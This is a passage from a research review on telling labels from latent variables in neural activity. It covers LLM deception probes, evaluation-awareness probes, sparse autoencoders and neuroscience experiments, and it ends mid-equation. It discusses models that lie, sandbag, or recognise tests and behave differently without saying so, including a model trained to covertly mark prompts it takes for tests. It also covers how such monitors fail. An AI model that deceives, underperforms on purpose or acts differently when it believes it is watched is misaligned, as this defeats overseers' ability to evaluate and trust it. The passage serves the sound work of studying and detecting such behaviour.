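Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models. The models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not mean to mislead anyone. They chose it for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood either way.

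They first tested the probes with each answer following the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. To remove this clue, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They also tested cases where truth conflicted with compliance with instructions. For example, they requested the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "[11]" and "(13)". The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always ranks the true answer as more truthful.

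| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

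Two of the probes fall below chance once the prompt no longer reveals the answer. The two that hardly change were trained on data in which the prompt doesn't indicate the label, which suggests that the others had learned to use information in the prompt. The training data doesn't fully explain the results, though, because another probe based on almost the same instruction pairs, but fitted by a different method, scored 0.824 in the middle column.

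In the compliance test, every probe in the table tends to rank the wrong sum in the right brackets as more truthful than the right sum in the wrong brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models to be honest, so a false answer usually breaks a rule, and a probe can do well in training by detecting broken rules. They also tested whether probes follow how likely an answer is, or what the character believes, and each explanation fitted some probes but not others. These tests don't cover every possibility, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed all of them almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

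### What the choice of instruction changes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, read the evidence more favourably. They began with a standard instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B, which averaged an AUC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 where the prompt openly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 where pressure led the model to deny facts it knew. They then wrote 57 new instruction pairs, some about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies.

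The best single probe, chosen using a few held-out examples, raised the average AUC by 0.032. When they instead chose the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, the gain was 0.108. This larger gain is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing their scores on the same datasets. But luck doesn't fully explain it. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other in 45% of cases, against about 6% expected by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

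Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, and the set of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The researchers infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content.

The percentages alone don't support that inference. The honest and deceptive examples in a pair share the same fact and differ only in the instruction, so changing the instruction changes the contrast the probe learns, while changing the fact alters both sides equally. The instruction should therefore have the larger effect regardless of whether the probe detects an intention, a role or only the instruction itself. The match between probes and kinds of deception is better evidence, because the artificial datasets were worded differently from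 the training prompts. Scores from probes trained on harmless contrasts, such as joking or role-play, also clustered separately.

One example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests that the standard probe may respond to compliance instead. The model is prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The test with the brackets gave similar results for other probes.

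### When such a probe is good enough

A monitor can be useful without detecting intent. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents that has an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards, so the probe can't have read the agents' intentions. It detected the second model's representation of falsification, which may be enough to decide which transcripts a person should check.

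Even so, a high AUC can accompany a low detection rate, because the AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be practical. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If an honest transcript has ten turns and false alarms occur independently, the 2% setting would flag about 18% of honest transcripts at least once, and the 1% setting about 10%.

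Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on how it will be used. Showing that a behaviour occurs can be enough to justify monitoring it or investigating further, but a safety case that has to hold under new conditions needs evidence about causes, including evidence from interventions. By that standard, a probe that also reacts to sarcasm could serve in a product where sarcasm is rare and someone reviews each alarm, but it would be poor support for a claim that a model has no deceptive intentions. Natarajan and colleagues likewise advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and to test probes on matching scenarios.

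Activations can contain the relevant information even when a probe fails on new texts. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play texts. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They then found the 100 directions along which the training texts' activations varied most, and restricted the probe to about 14 of them. This raised the AUCs to 0.929 and 0.832. Choosing those directions required labelled examples from the new datasets, so these scores are again a ceiling on what to expect without such examples. The directions the original probe relied on most did not transfer well, and appear to reflect surface features of the role-play texts.

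### Recognising a test or its format

Developers test models before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and have trained probes to detect it, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so these training sets don't separate being a test from looking like one.

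Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by having a language model rewrite user messages in benchmark format and adding free-form prompts from a conversation benchmark. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and the original user messages, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt.

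| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form prompt from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User message | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User message in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently responds to layout rather than style, since rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on it. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to recognise evaluation itself, but both kinds of user message come from the same collection of chats, so it could instead be recognising what those users tend to ask about. The paired probe flagged all of the free-form test prompts, even though these are only the opening lines of conversations and hardly look like a test. It also flagged none of the prompts from two collections of harmful requests that developers use for safety testing.

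Models' own judgements show a similar dependence on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell tests from ordinary use. The best AUC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts but 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose. Several models that had done well on the transcripts scored close to chance on those prompts. Probes, however, kept AUCs above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' answers below chance.

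If a probe still works after a rewrite, that only rules out the features the rewrite changed as the explanation, so it doesn't establish that the models still represented being tested but no longer reported it. Devbunova's standard probe still worked after a change of tone but not after a change of layout. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of detection, behaviour and control across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant, which suggests that "evaluation awareness", like "deception", is one label for several variables.

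These labels all come from the source of a prompt, which doesn't show whether the model recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while telling it the opposite lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison.

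Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.794 on user chats but only 0.512 on a benchmark made to study evaluation awareness. High scores on one of the four benchmarks mean little because the first word of the prompt predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

Factors other than the probes may partly explain the poor results. Donnelly and colleagues fitted the probes to the original model, and the later training may have changed how the model represents tests. The sign is also an imperfect label. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model's output mentions a test question, but not where that output expresses suspicion about the motives behind a request. One direction predicted the sign no better than chance on three benchmarks, but adding it to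 the activations raised the rate of signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%.

### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid the problem, because it learns its directions without labels. It approximates a layer's activity r as a weighted sum:

r ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and aᵢ is that feature's strength on a particular input, which is never negative. In the standard version, training minimises

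|r − r̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

where r̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. This is close to Olshausen and Field's model of image patches, with activations in place of pixels and directions in place of templates. The researcher's choices still affect which features it finds and what people call them.

The first of these choices is the text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If language models are similar, whether a concept gets its own feature depends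 on how often it occurs in the text the researcher picked. Deception may be too rare in a general collection of web pages to get one.

The way an autoencoder enforces sparsity also affects how many directions it recovers. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a design that allows a fixed number of features per input recovered 99.9% of them, while a design that fixes only the average number per input recovered three directions. The assumption of sparsity may also be wrong for some concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fork in chess, a useful concept that need not be rare.

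Sparsity also affects the boundaries between features. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature for "bank" can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" when a researcher allows more features. A general feature can also develop gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction. A feature for deception could similarly miss a kind of deception that has its own feature.

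To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then check whether the description helps a model predict where the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), these descriptions scored much lower on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the top examples, though still better than those for other methods. The top examples are a selected set of inputs, like the gratings a physiologist shows an animal. If they are all lies told by characters in stories, the labels "deception" and "fiction" fit them equally well.

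A good description also doesn't show that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those from trained models, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is itself sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one passage, and that a random network may largely preserve this structure.

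They do not conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in the random models they mostly still responded to only one word or a few. The scores do not reflect this difference, because they measure how well a description fits the activations, not how abstract the feature is.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder, for example by fixing its directions at random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 for targeted edits to a model's knowledge, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. One restricted version still had considerable room to learn, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

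Retraining with a different random seed can also change the features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them recur, although frequent and clear features, and broader groups of related features, tend to be stable. They advise researchers to treat the features as one of several valid approximate descriptions of the activations. A feature that recurs in every run is less likely to be an accident of training. But every run uses the same text, so two variables that always occur together in that text will still look like one.

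## Tests that separate the label from the latent variable

An experiment can tell whether neural activity represents a label s or a candidate latent variable z only if the two hypotheses predict different activity for some of its observations. Researchers have found several ways to arrange this, and each can fail for a different reason.

### Varying the stimulus and the latent variable independently

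The most direct test uses inputs for which s changes while z stays the same, or the reverse. In the example with two image templates, a grating at 0 degrees with contrast 0.5 contains the same amount of the 0-degree template as a grating at 30 degrees with contrast 1, because cos 60° = 0.5. A neuron that samples the strength of this template will respond identically to both, with a mean activity of 0.4. With the invented firing rates used earlier, the neuron that samples orientation and prefers 0 degrees would fire 10 spikes a second for the 0-degree grating and about 0.2 for the 30-degree one.

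Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2025), in *How to test Bayesian models using neural data*, turn this idea into a general method. They call stimuli that produce the same posterior under a given model *metamers*. If the model is right, metamers should produce indistinguishable neural responses under any neural code that depends only on the posterior. Researchers can therefore test a proposal about z before determining whether the neurons use sampling or a population code. The method can also distinguish similar models. In a version of the Gaussian scale mixture where the overall contrast is known, the same two gratings give mean activities of 0.50 and 0.40, so they are no longer metamers.

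Equal responses are weak evidence when a neuron is noisy or insensitive to both images. The comparison also needs pairs of images that differ as much physically but should produce different posteriors. Lengyel and colleagues have so far illustrated the method with simulations.

In artificial networks, researchers can control how strongly two labels correlate. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They then trained probes and sparse autoencoders on data in which they varied the correlation between pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and science. The probes identified each concept about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. So the training data need not be perfectly balanced, but it must contain enough sentences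 in which one property appears without the other. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

Each added rival variable multiplies the number of combinations to test. The four properties in this study already have 48, and a new variable with two values would double that number. Unusual combinations can also introduce their own cues. For example, a cheerful sentence about a failed experiment may be odd in ways that a model detects.

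### Keeping the stimulus and changing the inference

Another approach is to present the same stimulus in situations where the animal should infer different things from it. Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, while recording from midbrain dopamine neurons. These neurons signal the *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected, so they respond little to a fully expected reward.

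Mice smelled an odour and then waited for a reward, with a delay that varied between trials. The reward always came in one task and came on 90% of trials in the other. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, later repeated the experiment with delays between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds and four mice in each task.

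The stimulus parameter s is the delay, and if it alone determined the response, the two tasks would give the same results. The candidate for z is whether a reward is still on its way. When the reward is certain, a mouse that has waited a long time can expect it at any moment, so a late reward should cause a smaller response. When the reward may not come, a long wait is also evidence that this is one of the unrewarded trials. If f is the fraction of possible delays that have not yet passed, weighted by how often they occur, the probability that the reward is still coming is

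0.9f / (0.9f + 0.1)

The probability that a reward is still coming is 90% just after the odour, 82% when half the possible delays have passed and 47% when only a tenth remain. A late reward should therefore be more surprising than an early one and cause a larger response.

As predicted, the response to reward fell with delay in the certain task and rose in the uncertain one. Long waits alone do not explain the rise. In the uncertain task, rewards that followed a different odour always came after 2.8 seconds, and the response to them was smaller than the response to rewards that came after the same delay when the delay varied.

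Different mice learned the two tasks, so the groups could have differed in other ways, and the mice in the certain task did lick more while waiting. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes a design that avoids this by exposing each of 11 mice to both hidden states. The same odour came before a small reward in some blocks of five trials and a large one in others, so the mice had to infer the current state from past rewards.

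The dopamine pattern also doesn't show that a brain calculates beliefs. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained a recurrent network only to predict future reward from the sequence of odours and rewards. Its prediction errors showed the same opposite trends as the neurons' responses. Weighted sums of its activity accounted for 61% of the variance in the ideal beliefs in the certain task and 67% in the uncertain one. Smaller networks could still predict reward well, though their activity resembled beliefs less. Dopamine responses are therefore good evidence that expected reward depends on what the animal could infer, but they don't show which summary of the past produces that expectation.

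The interpretation of dopamine as a prediction error has recently been challenged, but according to *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), experiments by Qian and Burrell (2025) support it. Qian and Burrell changed how reliably cues predicted rewards and found that dopamine responses tracked prediction errors based on beliefs about the hidden state.

### Choosing how much to change the prior

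Vision experiments can change an animal's prior, and therefore its inference, by changing how often each orientation occurs. The responses of V1 neurons to a given image should then change if the neurons represent the posterior, but not if they represent only the likelihood. The prior has to change enough to have a detectable effect, but the two sets of stimuli must also overlap so that researchers can compare responses to the same image.

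*An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (March 2026) gives a method for finding the best compromise. The researcher trains one decoder to extract a likelihood from the activity and another to extract a posterior. The *information gap* is the expected difference in performance between the two decoders if both are as good as possible.

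Suppose that 80% of gratings tilt left in context A and 80% tilt right in context B, that the two contexts are equally common, and that one blurred image fits both tilts equally well. The correct posterior for a left tilt is 80% in A and 20% in B. If the neurons carry only the likelihood, their activity is the same in both contexts, so the best estimate a posterior decoder can produce from this activity alone is 50% in both. A likelihood decoder avoids this error because the researcher adds the correct prior afterwards. The gap between the two decoders is 0.28 bits for this image, but only about 0.01 bits for a clear image that favours one tilt by 99 to 1, because the prior then has little effect on the posterior.

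In simulations, the gap accurately predicted how much the decoders' performance would differ. For low-contrast gratings, a good design used two bell-shaped priors with centres about 30 degrees apart and standard deviations of about 20 degrees. Higher contrasts required narrower priors with closer centres. The gap was up to ten times smaller if the neurons represented posteriors than if they represented likelihoods, so a posterior code would be harder to confirm. The method also explains why much existing data can't show which of the two neurons represent. In 169 recording sessions with a single, uniform prior, the two decoders performed almost identically, as the theory predicts.

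The method assumes that both codes represent orientation, which is in doubt here. Suppose V1 neurons sample template strengths, using a prior that the animal learned from natural scenes and that doesn't change between contexts. Their responses to a given image would then be the same in both contexts, and the experiment would favour a likelihood code even though the neurons represent a posterior over template strengths.

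### Applying one model to new conditions

A correct model of z should keep working when the stimuli or the task change, whereas a label that merely correlates with z should fail when that correlation changes. Haefner and colleagues consider such generalisation the key to distinguishing the parts of a model, because within a single data set one can often redefine the generative model so that an approximate inference counts as exact.

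Rubin and colleagues tested generalisation between running directions. Their mice ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track, with water at both ends, while the researchers recorded from the hippocampus or the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The neural activity could represent position on the track or *trajectory phase*, the fraction of the current run the mouse has completed. A mouse 24 centimetres from the left end is a quarter of the way through a run to the right but three quarters of the way through a run to the left.

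A decoder trained to read trajectory phase from runs in one direction was tested on runs in the other. It worked in the cingulate cortex of all three mice, but failed in the hippocampus of all four. Position cannot explain the success, because the relation between position and phase is reversed on the way back. The failure in the hippocampus is harder to interpret because activity there differed between running directions, so a decoder for position might have failed too.

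A decoder can fail to transfer even when the neurons represent the same z throughout. In the template model, for example, weights for reading orientation from gratings fail on pictures of houses. A successful transfer can also mislead if z and s keep the same relation in the new condition.

A more demanding test is to predict neural activity from a model fitted to behaviour. Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2023), in *A General Method for Testing Bayesian Models with Neural Data*, started from a model of how observers judge the motion of an object against a moving background. They fitted its generative assumptions to the observers' judgements and derived predictions for neurons in area MT. They showed neural data from only ten neurons and one direction of background motion, too little to confirm the model.

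### Comparing responses with one another

Some tests compare neural responses with each other, so nobody has to decide what each neuron represents. One is the earlier comparison between spontaneous activity and the pooled activity that natural images evoke. Under the sampling hypothesis, the two should match if the system's model fits its surroundings, because then

∫ p(z|o) p(o) do = p(z)

In the two-template example, the samples for a single image have a variance of 0.2. Across images that follow the system's model, the posterior mean has a variance of 0.8, so the total is 1, matching the prior variance. For noise-free gratings at contrast 1 and all orientations, the total would be only 0.52, so the match should fail.

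The evidence from awake ferrets comes from *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011), which also reports that spontaneous and evoked activity became more alike as the animals grew up. This is consistent with a system gradually adapting its model to the world. If neurons instead represented orientation with random noise added, there would be no reason to expect either this change or the closer match with natural scenes.

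But the resemblance may have a simpler explanation. In the cortex of anaesthetised rats and cats, patterns of joint firing mostly reflected rises and falls in the firing rate of the whole population. Suppose a population is silent half the time, and each neuron has a 20% chance of firing in any brief interval the rest of the time. Each neuron then fires in 10% of intervals, and any two fire together in 2%, twice the 1% expected if they fired independently. If the population alternates in this way both with and without a stimulus, the patterns will match even if the cortex has no model of the world.

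*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* adds that even a one-way network with noise in its units and connections would probably have structured variability, which would change as the network learned. The specificity to natural scenes is harder to explain away, but natural scenes might produce fluctuations in overall firing rate closer to those of spontaneous activity. Even if the sampling interpretation is right, this comparison does not constrain the generative model, as Lengyel and colleagues point out, so it can't show whether z is a set of templates or something else.

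Their 2025 paper proposes a more informative comparison. If a model implies that the posterior for one stimulus is a mixture of the posteriors for two others, the neural responses should be related in the same way, though how closely depends on the code. For example, a neuron might fire an average of 20 spikes for clear leftward motion and 4 for clear rightward motion, while a third stimulus leaves the system undecided between the two.

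- Under a sampling code, half the responses should look like responses to leftward motion and half like responses to rightward motion, with an average of 12.
- Under a distributed distributional code, the average should also be 12, but the responses need not fall into two groups.
- Under a probabilistic population code, there is no reason to expect an average of 12, because activity is linear in log probabilities.

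The test requires a candidate model to calculate the mixtures, but it doesn't require a label for any neuron. If the relation fails, either the model or the assumed code could be wrong, so Lengyel and colleagues recommend testing the model with metamers first. The stimuli also need careful selection, because superimposing leftward and rightward dots, for example, may lead the system to infer that both motions are present rather than leave it undecided between them.

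### Starting from the structure of the activity

Researchers can also describe the activity first and look for its correlates afterwards. For the mice on the track, Rubin and colleagues used an algorithm that received no information about behaviour and placed moments with similar population activity close together on a map. If the neurons represent locations, activity at the two ends of the track should form separate groups. If they represent stages of a routine, activity during drinking should be similar at both ends.

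Hippocampal activity formed separate groups for the two ends, but cingulate activity did not. Moments when the mouse was running formed a line in the cingulate map, and Rubin and colleagues interpreted position along that line as trajectory phase only after finding it. Phase explained 67% of the variance in the neurons' activity, compared with 48% for time and 40% for speed and acceleration together.

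Rubin and colleagues caution that such a structure can come from the behaviour or the stimuli rather than the brain circuit. A mouse on a narrow track moves along a line, so many kinds of neural activity would form a line too. Their analysis of head-direction cells avoids this problem. The activity of these cells formed a ring both when mice were awake and during REM sleep, when the animals were not turning their heads to explore. Using tuning curves derived only from sleep, they could decode the direction an awake mouse was facing, except that the ring's starting point and direction were arbitrary.

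The choice of algorithm matters too, since a standard linear method did not reveal the separate groups in the hippocampus. Researchers can also only interpret a structure using the variables they thought to compare it with. Because both ends of the track had water, trajectory phase correlates with how close the mouse is to its next drink. The cingulate neurons could be tracking closeness to water instead of phase, and a run that ended without water would help to separate these explanations.

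### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn to produce a label that the network doesn't represent. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any assignment of labels to 1,000 texts perfectly, including one decided by coin flips. Its accuracy on those texts therefore isn't evidence that the network represents the label. If the labels were decided by coin flips, the probe's accuracy will fall to about 50% on new texts.

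A probe trained to identify a word's part of speech can score well on new texts by memorising each word's label, if the same words recur. To check for this, a researcher can give every distinct word a random label, keep it the same in all sentences, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. Suppose accuracy is 97% on the real labels (all figures here are invented). If it is 95% on the random ones, most of the success on the real labels may come from memorisation. If it is 60%, the real label is much easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary one.

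But this control can't distinguish s from a correlated z. In the earlier example, the probe that detected unreliable authors correctly predicted 90% of the false-statement labels. It would easily beat a probe for random labels, because authorship is present in the activations.

Untrained networks provide a different baseline. If a network with random weights scores as well as a trained one, learning can't be the reason for the score, as with the place-like units in networks that had never navigated. Hennig and colleagues found that some untrained recurrent networks could support accurate reward predictions and had activity that partly resembled beliefs. Such a network retains traces of recent odours and rewards, which already contain some of the relevant information. Only the trained networks also resembled beliefs in how their activity changed over time, so these dynamics are the more informative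 measure here.

A trained network may represent the variable even if an untrained network also scores high, because the trained one may use information that the untrained one merely contains. If the untrained network scores low, training could have produced a representation of s or of any variable that correlates with it, so the low score isn't enough to determine which one the trained network has learned.

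### Intervening on the activity

An intervention can distinguish the latent variable z from the stimulus s only if the researcher predicts a specific effect, as in the Othello experiments, where a fixed change from "yours" to "mine" altered the model's predicted moves as the rules require.

In 2018, Starkweather and colleagues made a similarly specific prediction about the medial prefrontal cortex, which might supply the dopamine system with beliefs about hidden states. Both of their tasks require a mouse to track time, but only the uncertain task requires it to infer whether a reward is coming. If the region supplies the inference, silencing it should disrupt the dopamine pattern only in the uncertain task, but if it supplies the timing, the pattern should change in both tasks.

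The experimenters gave prefrontal neurons an engineered receptor, then injected a drug that acts on it to silence the neurons. In a test of the method, more than 60% of recorded neurons fell to less than half their previous firing rate. The silencing eliminated the upward trend in the uncertain task but not the downward trend in the certain one. The drug had no such effect in mice without the receptor.

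This is good evidence that the region contributes to the inference. It doesn't show that prefrontal activity represents the belief, because the region might supply something that another area needs to calculate it. The silencing also had no measurable effect on how the mice licked while waiting, perhaps because the researchers silenced only one side of the brain, so the experiment connects the region to dopamine signals but not to behaviour.

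Mueller and colleagues used their known concepts to test whether interventions in language models are as specific as correlations suggest. By the usual correlational measures, most of their sparse autoencoder features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. For each concept, they took the best-correlated feature, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept.

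The intended concept changed as expected, but so did many others. For each feature, Mueller and colleagues divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all unrelated concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect. When they changed two features at once, the effects added up almost exactly, so the features didn't interfere with each other even though each affected several concepts.

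A feature can thus pass every correlational test for one concept and still be a poor way to control it. The size of the problem in ordinary use is less clear, because setting a feature to five times its highest natural value may push the model into states it never otherwise enters. Probes also measured the side effects, so some of those effects could reflect what the probes detect.

### How an intervention can succeed by the wrong route

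An intervention can produce exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose a network contains two units with these properties:

- Unit 1 has activation +1 for false statements and −1 for true ones, but later layers ignore it.
- Unit 2 has activation 0 for every ordinary input, but if it were active, later layers would make the answer "false" more likely.

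The network's usual answers depend on other units. A researcher who doesn't know this chooses the direction that gives both units equal weight. A probe that adds the two activations gets +1 for false statements and −1 for true ones, so it is perfectly accurate.

The researcher then takes a true statement, with activations (−1, 0), and changes the sum from −1 to +1, its value for a false statement. To do this along the chosen direction, the researcher has to increase each unit by 1, which gives (0, 1). Unit 2 is now active, so the network answers "false". The probe works because of unit 1, which has no effect on the answer, and the intervention works because of unit 2, which never carries information about the statement. Together, the two results can wrongly suggest that the network uses this direction to represent falsehood.

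Changing each unit separately would reveal the problem. Setting unit 1 to +1 does nothing, and unit 2 has an effect only at values that ordinary inputs never produce. In a real network, the two parts may be directions spread over thousands of units, so the researcher has to find them first. Comparing the altered activations with those that real inputs produce is useful, and so is removing the information from the direction without adding anything new. In the example, setting unit 1 to zero leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the network can't have been relying on it.

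### A factorial design for one probe

A researcher can combine several of these tests to examine the probe for false statements. In the original collection of texts, the label s (whether the statement is false) agreed with z (whether the author is of an unreliable kind) 90% of the time. A *factorial design* instead includes every combination of the two variables equally often. It might have 100 texts for each combination, including errors from encyclopaedias and correct dates from conspiracy websites. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on each combination without retraining it.

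The accuracies below are invented to show what different probes would do. The last column gives each probe's accuracy on the original collection.

| What the probe detects | False, unreliable author | False, reliable author | True, unreliable author | True, reliable author | Original collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unreliable author | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
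| A weighted sum of both | 95% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Either one | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 86% |

On the original collection, the probe that adds both cues scores slightly higher than the one that detects falsehood. The two middle columns, where s and z disagree, distinguish them. There, a probe for falsehood is equally accurate whoever the author is, a probe for unreliable authors is mostly wrong, and a probe that adds both cues is at chance. A probe that responds to either cue wrongly flags true statements from unreliable authors but still detects false statements from reliable ones. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error is 3 percentage points for an accuracy of 90% and 5 points for one of 50%, so sampling error is unlikely to make one of these patterns look like another.

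Equal accuracy in all four groups would suggest that the probe detects falsehood rather than authorship, but the probe might still be detecting what the model takes to be false. The researcher could test this by adding four matching groups of statements that the model is mistaken about. A probe that detects the model's own view would be wrong on most of these statements, whoever wrote them.

A researcher can also intervene by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model reads a true statement about geography, then asking it to continue the text with a passage about chemistry. If the direction represents falsehood, the model should treat the geographical statement as false but make no more errors than usual about chemistry. If it represents an unreliable author, the model should make more errors about chemistry too.

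## How far the latent variable can be determined at all

The tests described so far compare the experimenter's variable with a rival that someone has already proposed. Even if one candidate for z passes them all, another might pass them too. A sceptic can argue from this possibility that the question often has no single right answer:

1. Recordings do not settle what z is, because anyone whose prediction fails can blame the choice of z, the generative model or the neural code.
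2. The inputs do not settle it, because different latent variables can produce exactly the same observations.
3. Interventions do not settle it, because a flexible enough way of matching activity to variables makes almost any algorithm fit.
4. Therefore nothing determines a unique z.

### Three assumptions that trade off

Any prediction about neural activity depends on assumptions about the latent variable z, the generative model and the code, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong, as Haefner and colleagues point out. For example, contrast-invariant tuning in V1 is evidence against neurons that sample orientation, but a theorist can account for it by changing z to template strengths or by changing the code to a probabilistic population code. In such a code for orientation, doubling every neuron's activity narrows the posterior without changing the shape of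 any tuning curve. A theorist can also correct a prediction by changing the generative model, as adding overall contrast to the template model did for variability.

Behaviour can also be consistent with more than one model. A model based on sampling predicted that decision-makers would give too much weight to evidence from early in a trial. A later model, which adjusts the parameters of a distribution step by step instead of sampling, predicted the same bias.

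Haefner and colleagues reply that one set of assumptions should explain tuning, variability, spontaneous activity and behaviour together, across many stimuli and tasks. Changing z to fit the tuning curves also changes the predictions about variability, which may then fail. The later study of early evidence partly did this by explaining behaviour in two related tasks with the same generative model and inference algorithm. Silencing a brain area could also help distinguish a sampling code from a population code. In a sampling code, silence means certainty that the area's latent variable is zero, so activity in connected areas should become less variable. Average activity in those areas should instead fall in a population code, where silence means a lack of information.

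This is a good answer to assumptions added only to save a hypothesis from a single result. It doesn't help when two descriptions predict the same data for every possible recording, as when neurons that sample template strengths also form a population code for orientation. Haefner and colleagues call for theoretical work on which combinations are equivalent in this way. They also say it is an open question whether any one set of assumptions will generalise across stimuli and tasks.

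### Different latent variables, same images

Another approach is to work out z from the inputs, since a system that models images well has presumably learned latent variables that explain them. This reasoning is part of the appeal of Olshausen and Field's templates. The approach works only if one set of variables explains the images better than any other.

With normal priors, they don't. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the templates and z the list of their strengths. A rotation R turns the list of strengths without changing its length, and its transpose Rᵀ reverses the turn, so

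Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz)

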